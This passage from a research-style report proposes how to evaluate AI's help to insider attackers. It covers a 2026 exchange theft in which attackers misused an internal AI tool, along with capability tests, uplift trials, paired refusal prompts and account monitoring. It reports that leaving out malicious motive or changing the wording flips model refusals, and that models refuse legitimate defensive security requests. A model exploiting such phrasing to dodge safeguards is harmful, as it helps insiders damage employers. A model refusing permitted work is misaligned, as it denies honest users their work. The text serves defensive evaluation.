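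The last row describes people who would have attacked anyway and now choose something more ambitious, such as wiping a database instead of copying a customer list. The number of attacks hardly changes, but the damage more than doubles. A company that tracks only its yearly number of incidents would miss almost all of this increase.

Better defences could offset some of the increase. If employers' own use of AI stopped 21% of all attacks, simple and programmed alike, the number of attacks would fall back to 20. Returning the damage to its original level would require stopping 58% of attacks, or concentrating on the expensive ones.

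### AI tools with permissions of their own

AI can also give insiders more opportunity without giving them more skill. Many employers now give staff AI tools that have permission to read files, send messages or run programs on the company's systems. If a tool has broader permissions than the person using it, that person may be able to use it to reach files or systems that their own account can't.

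Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and only five of them can open the payroll file. It then installs an assistant that can read every file and doesn't check who is asking. Now all 1,000 can get the payroll data by typing a question, which they already know how to do. If 1% of staff would misuse the data, the expected number of people with both the motive and the access rises from 0.05 to 10.

In late October 2026, thieves used a company's own AI tool in one of the largest thefts on record, taking about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. This was therefore not an insider attack, but the thieves succeeded largely by getting into the position of an insider.

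*Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) summarises the company's preliminary account of the hack. A Binance engineer downloaded a technical test containing malicious code during a fake recruitment process. The attackers then moved across several developers' devices, misusing an internal AI tool along the way, and eventually reached a service that authorises transfers from the exchange's wallets. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also misused a developer tool that someone had tampered with.

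The thieves apparently didn't need to break the wallets' encryption. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, Binance said it had found no sign that anyone had obtained the private keys, the secret codes that control the money. The attackers had submitted withdrawals through a service meant to process them. Binance's account doesn't show that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself.

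A dishonest Binance engineer could have skipped the fake interview and started with a work laptop and, presumably, permission to use the internal tools. But one engineer might still not have been able to steal the money alone, because the attackers had to cross several people's machines to reach the wallet service. Automation may also have helped the attackers after the theft, as Greig describes thousands of seemingly automated transactions over several days that disguised where the money had come from. Even so, by November 3 Binance said about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted.

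Binance's repairs were largely about access. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the company rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. Security specialists have begun to call workplace AI agents "digital insiders". Lasky (2026) uses the term in *Executive Q&A*, an interview with an executive at the contractor GDIT about rethinking these agents' privileges. The phrase is a useful reminder that these tools need limits on their access, as employees do, but when an employee directs the tool, the motive is still the employee's.

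Companies could fix the payroll example by letting a tool open only what the person asking could open, and by recording each request under that person's name. But many companies also have sensitive files in folders that all staff can technically open and almost nobody knows about. An assistant that searches everything its user is allowed to see could find those files in seconds, even for someone who has never written code.

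## What do current misuse evaluations measure?

Most misuse evaluations for cyberattacks test a model's hacking ability. Such a test would not reveal the danger of an AI office assistant that finds a forgotten payroll file for a curious employee, because finding the file takes no hacking ability. Other evaluations measure whether a model refuses harmful requests or how much it helps a person, and their designers nearly always assume the attacker is an outsider. AI companies' safety documents do mention insiders, but mainly as people who might steal or misuse the companies' own models.

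### Can the model do it?

The most common test of hacking ability is a capture-the-flag exercise, a puzzle in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one set of these in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

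Each puzzle tests one skill or a few. A simulated network also tests whether a model can link many steps into a whole attack, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in all 12 of its runs on the AI Security Institute's hardest network. The model usually works alone in both kinds of test. These tests can show what the model can do, but not whether a particular person would think to ask for it or could have done it without the model.

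### Will it refuse?

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, then test the safeguards separately by sending harmful requests and counting refusals. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one such refusal test.

The protection this gives depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Suppose every request has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through. Someone who needs one answer and asks ten times has a 59% chance of getting it, while someone who needs ten different answers and asks once for each has almost no chance of getting all ten. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban a customer who keeps trying. Muneeb Akhter is known to have asked an AI tool only two questions on the afternoon he deleted his former employer's databases.

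His questions were also about clearing logs, which administrators do for ordinary reasons. A tester might leave such questions out of a set of harmful requests, and a model that always refused them would annoy many honest customers. Refusal tests work best when the request itself reveals harmful intent, but an insider's request often looks like routine work.

### Does it help a person?

An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who don't. The best recent example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The tasks resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group,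 a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models had already done well on written biology tests, which suggests that uplift shouldn't be inferred from benchmark scores alone.

What an evaluation measures also depends on its comparison group. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) describes a virology trial in which Anthropic gave one group Claude Mythos Preview without its safeguards, another group the older Claude Opus 4.6, and a third group no AI. This design can separate what the new model adds from what people could already get from the old one.

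An uplift study comes closest to measuring how much AI would help an insider, but its result applies only to people like the participants. A laboratory study of novices can't show how much an administrator who already knows where the backups are would gain from AI.

### Whom the companies have in mind

AI companies use test results to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical means, roughly, that it could do such things against many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk,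 and a Critical one needs safeguards even during development.

These definitions describe the target and the degree of automation, but don't specify whether the attacker is a novice, a criminal group or a state. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* lists examples of what a High model might help with, including complex intrusions and exploits for unknown flaws. Mostly, the people who need this help are those who have to get past a defence. A clerk who can approve her own payments doesn't have to get past one, and a model far below High could write her fake invoices.

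Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" using deployed or stolen models, which is broad enough to include an employee. But Google sets its critical thresholds where a model could contribute to severe harm. Helping an administrator wipe one company's servers might not reach that level, even if it were a disaster for the company.

Anthropic's concern about Mythos Preview in April 2026 also extended beyond any one workplace. Delaney and colleagues report that the company held back a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, which would have sped up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. Few of the insiders in the case files needed to exploit an unknown flaw.

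OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents do discuss employees with valid access, but they mean people inside an AI company, not a customer who uses Claude or ChatGPT to attack the bank where they work. OpenAI writes that its safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Anthropic's February 2026 risk report acknowledges that its security standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, because defending against them would take more investment than the company has made so far.

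The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the weaknesses exploited, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. A developer could write such a scenario about a customer who is an angry administrator as easily as one about a criminal gang.

### Which stages does AI make cheaper?

In their framework for Google DeepMind, Rodriguez and colleagues start from the attack rather than the model. They reason that the main danger is AI sharply reducing the time and effort needed for stages that used to take experts a long time, so they first had to identify those stages.

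The researchers asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate how many working days and how much money a Google cyber expert of median skill would need, without AI, for each stage of 13 well-known attacks. The attacks dated from 2010 onwards and included Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and SolarWinds, which spread through a software supplier's updates. The researchers priced the days at a salary of $500,000 a year and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total cost as a bottleneck.

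Building the malicious tools was the most expensive stage, at 36% of the total cost on average, followed by gathering information about the target at 19%. The three stages of getting in (delivering the tools, exploiting a flaw and installing a foothold) together made up only 21%. Controlling the tools remotely made up 6%, and the final theft or destruction 18%.

These shares can show what happens when an attacker skips the early stages. Suppose one insider has to build and use a malicious program, while another only has to carry out the final act with permissions they already have. The table shows how much each attacker would save, as a share of their own total cost, if AI halved the cost of one stage.

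| AI halves the cost of | Outsider | Insider who builds a program | Insider who uses normal permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Building the tools | 18% | 34% | 0% |
| Getting in | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Remote control | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| The final act | 9% | 16% | 50% |

The method can handle insiders if someone removes the stages they don't need. It would then show correctly that better exploits help little when someone already has an account, and that programming help is more useful to an insider who needs a program than to an outsider. But the 50% in the last column may mean very little, because cutting the time to copy a customer list from ten minutes to five won't make an honest employee steal it.

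The bigger problem is that the imaginary attacker is a Google security expert. Estimating the cost of a stage from an expert's working days assumes that the attacker already has the skill and only needs time. An accounts clerk who has never programmed would have to learn to write a logic bomb, find someone who could, or ask an AI, so her cost can't be calculated from an expert's days and salary.

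Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 unpublished puzzles that tested the bottlenecks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them, including only one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest for operational security, which includes avoiding detection, at 40%, and lowest for exploiting flaws, at about 6%. Much stronger models have appeared since early 2025, so these rates are out of date. The pattern is still interesting because insiders also need to avoid detection, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests often neglected this skill.

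"A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI" covers seven types of attack, none of them specific to insiders: phishing, malware, overloading a service, intercepting communications, two ways of attacking websites, and exploiting unknown flaws. The selection drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and favoured attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

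### How likely is each step to succeed?

Murray and colleagues do specify the attackers in their risk models, which come from the research organisation SaferAI. Their five-level scale starts with an amateur who has a few days and up to $1,000, and ends with the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Of their nine scenarios, one involves an amateur, five involve small or medium-sized criminal groups, and three involve state-level attackers.

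None of the current misuse evaluations involves an employee. The closest one involves a small group that buys stolen login details, then steals data to extort money. The group starts with access to an employee's account but lacks an employee's knowledge of the organisation.

Their most detailed model describes a ransomware gang of about ten people attacking a company with 75 to 250 staff. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang has no access at the start, and must succeed at every step. Without AI, the most likely values are 60% for getting in, 50% for running its code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 85% for finding its way around, 65% for moving to other machines, 90% for collecting data, 90% for keeping remote control, 85% for getting the data out and 80% for locking the files. Multiplying these gives a success rate of about 6%. (Elsewhere in the model, Murray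 and colleagues use a rounder 10%.)

An insider can be put into the same model by setting the steps they skip to 100%.

| Attacker | Steps skipped | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Outside gang | None | 6% |
| Employee with an ordinary account | Getting in | 11% |
| Administrator | Getting in, gaining privileges | 15% |
| Administrator at the controls of the right systems | Also finding their way around, moving to other machines and remote control | 31% |

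These figures are rough, because each step has a wide range of plausible values and an insider may be better or worse than a gang at the remaining steps. But they show that the benefit of AI depends on where the attacker starts. If AI raised the chance of getting in from 60% to 90%, the gang would succeed 50% more often and the other three attackers would gain nothing. If it raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 75%, all four would succeed 50% more often.

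In the nine risk models, AI was estimated to help most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. An insider could benefit from the last two. However, most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. Human experts worked on only the ransomware scenario.

Estimating how many insiders would attack is harder than estimating how likely they are to succeed. For ransomware gangs, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups known or thought to rent ransomware and narrowed them to about ten that fit the scenario, each making 200 attempts a year. No comparable count exists of administrators who want to wreck their employer's servers, and most of them would have only one employer to attack.

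Murray and colleagues also point out that their method works poorly for types of attacker that don't yet exist. For example, if no unskilled hackers attack uranium plants today, the starting number is zero, and multiplying it by any estimate of AI's effect still gives zero. The same problem arises for employees who have the motive and access but not the skill.

Like Rodriguez and colleagues, they kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That is a sensible way to find where AI is dangerous, but it would exclude fraud that a bank clerk commits with everyday commands. Neither set of scenarios can therefore show what share of all attacks AI leaves unchanged.

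### Insiders at AI companies

An employee of an AI company may have a more powerful tool than anyone outside it. Mythos Preview was available within Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, and developers also test versions of their models that lack the usual safeguards.

Laws in California and New York require the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their models' internal use, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers covers insider threats. Delaney and colleagues propose what the resulting reports should contain. For insiders, they organise the evidence under three headings:

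- **Means.** How much an internal model helps beyond what public models offer, and whether it refuses clearly harmful requests even from authorised staff.
- **Motive.** How the company vets people for sensitive jobs, and how many it has flagged as a concern.
- **Opportunity.** How many people can use each kind of model, whether the company logs what they do, and how its defences hold up in tests where an insider has help from a foreign state.

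They suggest that companies send this part to regulators confidentially, since it could guide a malicious employee. They also expect arguments based on a lack of means to fail first as models improve.

This is much closer to how insider attacks work than a hacking score is, but it covers a narrow group. Delaney and colleagues exclude harm an insider does without using the company's internal models. Their reports would therefore leave out someone who hid a recording device in an AI company's conference room, as prosecutors allege one OpenAI engineer did. They would also leave out anyone at another kind of company who asked a public chatbot for help with a logic bomb.

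Their standard for acceptable risk is also relative, in that a company should show that its internal model doesn't add meaningful risk beyond what public tools already pose. If public models could already help an employee take over a network, a slightly better internal model would pass, even though the total risk from insiders had risen a great deal.

Google's framework is less demanding on this point. It requires safeguards against misuse only when a model with dangerous capabilities is released externally, though it also calls for security against model theft.

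### Why test skill at all?

One advantage of skill-based tests is that other people can repeat them. A model passes if it finds the hidden text, so testers can compare this month's model with last year's. Murray and colleagues looked at 24 sets of cybersecurity tests and used only two, partly because they wanted fixed scoring and realistic tasks. Choosing tests this way leaves some abilities untested. The team found no suitable test of social engineering (manipulating people), which an embezzler may need far more than programming.

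Skill tests also produce results quickly enough to give a warning. The biology trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. OpenAI's capture-the-flag score nearly tripled between August and November 2025. In December, OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model might reach High. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and has since said it can't rule out Critical for a newer model. Anyone following the scores had months to prepare. Google sets "alert thresholds" that are meant to trigger a closer look before a model becomes dangerous.

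Uplift studies can't assess future models in the same way, because they need a model that already exists. Murray and colleagues note that some of these studies would be impossible to run, since no researcher can recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic spying campaign.

A low score can be more informative than a high one. If a model can't gain an administrator's powers even when testers give it good tools and plenty of computing time, it probably can't do so for a disgruntled employee either. Such low scores are becoming less common as models improve. A high score doesn't show how many employees want those powers or already have them.

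The last argument is about the developer's responsibility. Skill tests help a developer decide whether to train a model to refuse, limit who may use it, or delay its release. The developer can't settle a customer's pay dispute or close a dismissed administrator's account. Muneeb Akhter's open account helped his attack more than the AI tool did, but an AI company could have changed only the tool.

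## How should an evaluation of insider misuse be designed?

An evaluation of insider misuse should put people in an employee's position, with a working account and some knowledge of the company, and compare how they do with and without AI. The main constraint is the number of participants. Where insiders already succeed without help, even a careful trial needs hundreds of people to detect a difference, so the evaluation should focus mostly on tasks where a lack of technical skill often stops insiders. It should also test how the model responds to requests that either an honest or a malicious employee could make.

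### Choosing the scenarios

The AI Security Institute's fraud tests are a useful starting point. Mai chose romance scams, impersonation of executives and identity theft because they are common and costly, and police and policy officials checked the scenarios. Each scenario had three versions, in which the attacker was a non-technical criminal, a technical criminal or an organised group. None of the attackers was an employee, but testers could build insider scenarios the same way from court records and CERT's case files.

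| Scenario | What participants start with | How much technical skill matters |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a false supplier | A clerk's login and the right to approve small payments | Hardly at all |
| Taking documents to a competitor | A researcher's login and a week's notice | A little, to sort the files |
| Damaging systems after a dismissal | An administrator's account that could close at any moment | Somewhat, mainly for speed |
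| Arranging damage for after leaving | An administrator's account and several weeks | A lot |
| Reaching files beyond one's own permissions | An ordinary account | A lot |

If 20 scenarios followed the proportions in CERT's 2008 count, only one or two would involve programming. Testers should include more of these and then weight the results. For example, if AI raises success from 95% to 97% in ordinary attacks and from 30% to 70% in programmed ones, and 7.5% of attacks are programmed, the average gain is about 5 percentage points. If a programmed attack also does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, weighting by damage raises the gain to 19 points. Testers should publish both figures, because the difference comes entirely from the weights.

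Some scenarios, such as an ordinary employee taking over a whole network, will have few precedents. Weighting them by past frequency would give them almost no effect on the results, so testers should report them separately.

### Building the company

MITRE ran its 2021 insider experiment on a live company network, which is realistic but unsuitable for testing sabotage. A simulated company is safer. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for software that detects insiders, generates the records of an invented organisation. To keep the records consistent, an ordinary program tracks the facts, such as who logged in and when, and language models write only the text of messages. Of the 2,904 records, 96.4% are harmless, so a detector has to find the remaining 105 or so. Testers would have to add working computers and accounts before anyone could attack the simulated company.

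Participants could spend a few days doing ordinary work in the test environment before learning that their role is malicious. Someone who has processed invoices all week will know which ones get checked better than someone who has read a briefing sheet. Participants should also come from the jobs being studied, unlike those in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of whom were undergraduates.

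The company also needs working controls, including logs, second approvals for large payments and a person who responds to alerts. Testers could randomly assign half of the participants to a version with weaker controls. Suppose AI raises success from 40% to 70% under the weak controls, but only from 10% to 12% under the strong ones. An employer could remove most of AI's benefit to attackers by improving its controls. If AI instead raises success under the strong controls from 10% to 60%, those controls had worked only because most employees lacked the skill to get past them.

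### What to compare

Three groups are enough for a basic trial: one with no outside help, one with ordinary web search, and one with search and AI. The success rate of the group with no help gives *s*, the skilled share, for that task. The uplift is the difference in success rate between the search group and the AI group. Mai's tests had no search group and relied instead on experts to judge what a search would have found.

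Keeping the search group from using AI takes some effort, since search engines now show AI answers. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. They also gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Employees who use AI every day might get more help from it than these participants did.

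The choice of AI system also matters, because an insider trial that tested only a chatbot could be misleading within months. For RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the AI Security Institute commissioned, 157 people attempted hacking tasks between September 2025 and January 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the uplift from AI was not statistically significant, and that participants almost never solved the harder tasks even with AI. They then compared people with AI agents, which can run commands themselves, and concluded that AI as of April 2026 had made hacking much more widely available to people without expertise.

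AI could also make an insider less successful, for example by giving a wrong command that sets off an alert. Testers should therefore use a statistical test that can detect a change in either direction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term partly because the word implies improvement.

### Scoring the attacks

An evaluation should score success, time, damage and detection separately, because AI may help an attacker on one measure and hurt them on another. Suppose 60% of the search group complete a theft, and the company detects 20% of those thefts within a week. In the AI group, 80% complete a theft, but the company detects 50% of the thefts in that time because the participants copied more files. The AI group completes more thefts, but only 40% of its participants steal without being detected within a week, compared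 with 48% of the search group.

The measure of damage should include the cost of recovery, since deleting a database matters much less if there is a good backup. Time matters most in the dismissal scenario. Testers should write down what counts as success before the trial starts, and the people scoring the results should not know which participants had access to AI.

Recording how far each person got is also worthwhile. Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed the core tasks, but the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. A trial that recorded only complete success would have missed these differences.

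### How many people it takes

The number of people needed depends on the success rates with and without AI. If *p* is the success rate with search and *q* the rate with AI, each group needs roughly

*n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²*

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance and 80% power. With these, the trial has a 5% chance of showing a difference if AI makes none, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

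Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 80% requires about 80 people in each group (7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04). Distinguishing 90% from 95% requires about 430 (7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025). In both cases, as in every row of this table, AI halves the failure rate.

| Success with search | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20 |
| 40% | 70% | 40 |
| 60% | 80% | 80 |
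| 80% | 90% | 200 |
| 90% | 95% | 430 |
| 95% | 97.5% | 900 |

Proving a small improvement takes many people and many hours. A trial with three groups of 80 needs 240 people, and one with three groups of 430 needs 1,290. If each person spends 10 hours on the task, as in MITRE's first experiment, the smaller trial takes 2,400 hours and the larger one takes 12,900.

For the simplest attacks, a small pilot can show that a full trial isn't worth running. If 20 out of 20 clerks succeed in paying a false supplier without help, the true unaided success rate is probably at least 83%, so AI can't add more than about 17 percentage points.

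Tasks can also be too hard. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. With a baseline of 6.6%, detecting even a doubling would take about 320 people per group. The researchers had also expected growing cells to be difficult, but 55% of the internet group managed it. Testers should therefore run a pilot without AI and adjust the tasks until perhaps 20% to 60% of people succeed.

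Some researchers don't think uplift studies should aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tried out a laboratory protocol on volunteers and concluded that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for such studies, which should instead describe how AI changes people's behaviour. Many studies are small in any case. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, had groups of 10 and 47 people.

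Watching 10 administrators may reveal that they ask AI for something nobody had thought to test. But with 20 people in a group, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 points, which is too wide to show whether a new safeguard works. A sensible design starts with a small descriptive study and saves the larger trial for the one or two tasks where AI seems to matter most.

### Why refusal tests struggle

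A model usually can't tell whether an employee has permission to do something. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone fixing the code or someone planning to attack it. Insiders often ask about routine administration, and those requests are at least as ambiguous.

Without a way to check permission, models rely heavily on how people phrase a request. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, with different introductions. All three refused one version and complied with the other. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents, whose refusals depended almost entirely on the wording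 of the request rather than the setting they were working in.

Malicious users can get more usable answers by leaving out their motive. Mai's tests compared openly criminal and innocent requests for the same information. Innocent wording raised the average score by 0.86 points on a six-point scale of how ready the answers were to use in a crime, though most answers remained of little use. The user's apparent technical skill made very little difference.

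Models also refuse honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 43.8% of those about making systems more secure, but none about analysing logs.

Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make the models more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission and 11.6% of those that didn't. The two groups could have contained different kinds of request, so Campbell and colleagues also removed the mention of permission from the first group, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The models may have learned that people trying to trick them often claim to have permission. All three models dated from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

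### Paired prompts

A better refusal test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request in different contexts. In one, an administrator asks how to clear old logs because a disk is full and a manager has approved the work. In the other, the administrator has already mentioned being fired an hour ago. A good model should help in the first case and refuse in the second. Testers should also include a version with no context, since this is what a model will usually see. That version has no single right answer, but its refusal rate shows how much the developer is inconveniencing honest users.

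*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) already tests both kinds of error, using 580 prompts with safe and unsafe examples of each type, plus a separate set of longer conversations. For insiders, the safe and unsafe versions should share the same final request, so that only the context can explain a difference in the model's responses. Each pair also needs several phrasings. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most tests of excessive refusal judge each prompt separately, so they don't show whether slightly rewording a prompt without changing its meaning would turn an acceptance into a refusal.

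For an agent, the context could be in the company's systems instead of the conversation. The agent might find a record showing that the user's employment has ended, or an unapproved request to delete a database. The test would measure whether the agent looks for such records and acts on them. A skilled insider might forge an approval, so some pairs should include a forged one.

Counting wrongful refusals matters because malicious requests are probably rare. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 requests about logs come from people planning harm. A strict model refuses 90% of the malicious requests and 20% of the honest ones. A more lenient model refuses 70% and 2%, respectively. The strict model refuses nine malicious requests instead of seven, but it also refuses about 20,000 honest ones instead of about 2,000. A test that reported only the refusal rates for malicious requests would make the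 strict model look clearly better.

Linder and colleagues propose judging a request by what it would do rather than by what the user says about it, which should reduce the effect of a clever introduction. Their framework considers how much of an attack the answer would complete, how harmful the attack could be, how much expertise the attack takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often honest users make the same request. But many insider requests are simple and common, so they would tend to pass. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that judging prompts one at a time misses attackers who divide a task into harmless-looking pieces.

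### Verified users

AI companies can't verify from a prompt who sent it, so they have begun to check users' identities. OpenAI started its programme for cybersecurity work in February 2026. Individuals must show government identification, and since September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires requests to concern systems the user owns or has permission to test.

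Verifying users makes a large difference to what a model will do for them. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing code to show that a flaw was exploitable, while the version for approved defenders completed 92%.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access. Security staff and independent researchers can apply for the lowest. Organisations that want to carry out simulated attacks must confirm that their staff have passed background checks, and in-house teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The highest level is for testing critical systems such as power grids. On larger business plans, the employer's administrator decides which staff get access. Mass destruction of data is forbidden at every level.

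These checks should stop many outsiders, but they are less useful against insiders. A security engineer who becomes angry with their employer after being verified stays verified. Most known insiders turned against their employers after they joined, and most saboteurs in CERT's study had technical jobs, so some would probably have qualified. On Anthropic's Team plan, the access also covers every user in the organisation, including people with no security role.

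An evaluation should therefore include someone who passed every check a year ago and now wants revenge. OpenAI lists the use of trusted access outside its approved purpose among the risks it plans for. But the severe attacks it analyses in detail, such as disruption of critical infrastructure and intrusions into financial systems that cause billions in losses, are much larger than most insider cases.

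### Watching accounts over time

A company can also look for patterns across everything an account does. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds. It may then monitor them more closely, switch them to a more cautious version of the model, restrict their access to the most advanced cyber abilities, or ban them. OpenAI calls this "a coarse tool" because honest security work can look suspicious.

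Account-level monitoring works best against persistent users, such as someone who repeatedly asks for help linking several exploits together. Muneeb Akhter, who asked two questions about logs, might never have reached a threshold. To test the monitoring, testers could write long account histories in which months of routine administration end with a few harmful requests. They would count how many harmful answers the user gets before the system reacts, and how often it flags similar accounts with no harmful requests.

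The employer often knows the missing context, such as that it fired the user that morning. OpenAI can already send business customers automatic alerts when an agent seems to be acting outside its user's instructions. But these alerts aren't designed to catch an agent that deletes a database because a malicious employee told it to, since that agent is following instructions. An alert for misuse by employees would need a different rule, such as flagging any mass deletion that nobody else has approved. Such an alert would also let employers see more of what their staff ask an AI, so testers should count false alarms about honest employees.

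### Does the model calm people down?

AI could also affect whether someone wants to attack. An employee who complains to a chatbot about a missed promotion might get sympathy and advice on making a formal complaint, or a reply agreeing that the manager deserves whatever happens. No published study seems to have tested this directly for workplace sabotage.

The closest existing tests concern self-harm and violence. OpenAI uses difficult conversations in which no single message reveals the user's intent, and checks whether the model detects the danger and tries to calm the situation. Astra did much better than earlier models. Testers could write similar conversations about unfair bosses and small bonuses and score whether the replies encourage revenge, ignore the anger or suggest a reasonable next step.

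Testing what the model writes doesn't measure how people react to it. A human trial could recruit people who already have a mild grievance at work and randomly assign them to discuss it with an AI, write about it privately or do neither. The trial would need to measure a common outcome, such as anger a week later or minor cheating in a paid task, because changes in rare outcomes are hard to detect. If AI raised the share of staff with a motive for sabotage from 1% to 1.2%, attacks would rise by a fifth, but detecting that increase in motive directly would take about 43,000 people per group.

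A model might also tempt an employee by revealing a gap in the company's controls. Testers could ask an AI office assistant how to submit an invoice and see whether its answer also mentions that nobody checks invoices under $5,000. An auditor has a good reason to ask about unchecked invoices, so this test needs paired prompts as well.

Researchers shouldn't deliberately make people furious with their real employers or encourage them to attack a real system. An ethics board should approve any trial that touches on motive. Participants should be able to leave without penalty, and nobody should share their answers with their employers. Some results may be too useful to attackers to publish in full. Hong and colleagues had outside experts assess the risks of publication, and Mai shares the fraud prompts only with verified researchers.

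### Cost, realism and who should run the tests

Human trials are expensive and go out of date quickly, but most of an evaluation doesn't need people. Mai ran 20,088 automated evaluations on 14 models. Developers could run paired prompts and simulated accounts for every major release, and repeat the human trial when those tests suggest the model has become much more useful to an insider. They could also share one simulated company instead of each building their own. Even the large version of the trial, with 1,290 people, would take fewer total hours than the biology trial, in which 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions.

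The artificial setting is harder to deal with. Participants in every group are pretending, so it probably distorts the success rates more than the difference between groups. But the trial could still overstate the uplift if real insiders are too afraid of leaving evidence to ask an AI, or understate it if a frightened person working alone depends on AI more than a relaxed volunteer does. Researchers could check the results against court cases that include an insider's AI conversations, as more of them become public.

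Employers have good reason to run some of these tests, because they know their own systems and staff. But a small company can't recruit 240 people, and no employer can test a model before its developer releases it. Developers also see how people use a model across thousands of companies. The practical arrangement is for developers to run the general tests and publish the results, and for employers to test their own controls with the tools their staff use.

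The safeguards divide in a similar way.

| Developers | Employers |
|---|---|
| Train models to refuse when the context shows harmful intent, and count wrongful refusals | Close accounts at dismissal and change shared passwords |
| Verify users who need riskier abilities | Decide which staff need those abilities, and review the list |
| Monitor accounts for patterns of misuse | Keep logs that the people they cover can't delete |
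| Let business customers limit what an agent can reach | Set those limits, and require a second person for large payments and mass deletions |
| Send alerts that an employer can act on | Keep backups out of any one person's reach, and handle grievances fairly |

Some of these safeguards depend on both Anthropic and the customer. Anthropic advises customers to treat its special access like any other privileged access, which means removing it when someone leaves. Anthropic can provide a way to remove access, but only the employer knows when it has dismissed someone. An employer could easily test this by pretending to dismiss a volunteer from the security team and timing how long the volunteer's accounts, including AI accounts, keep working.
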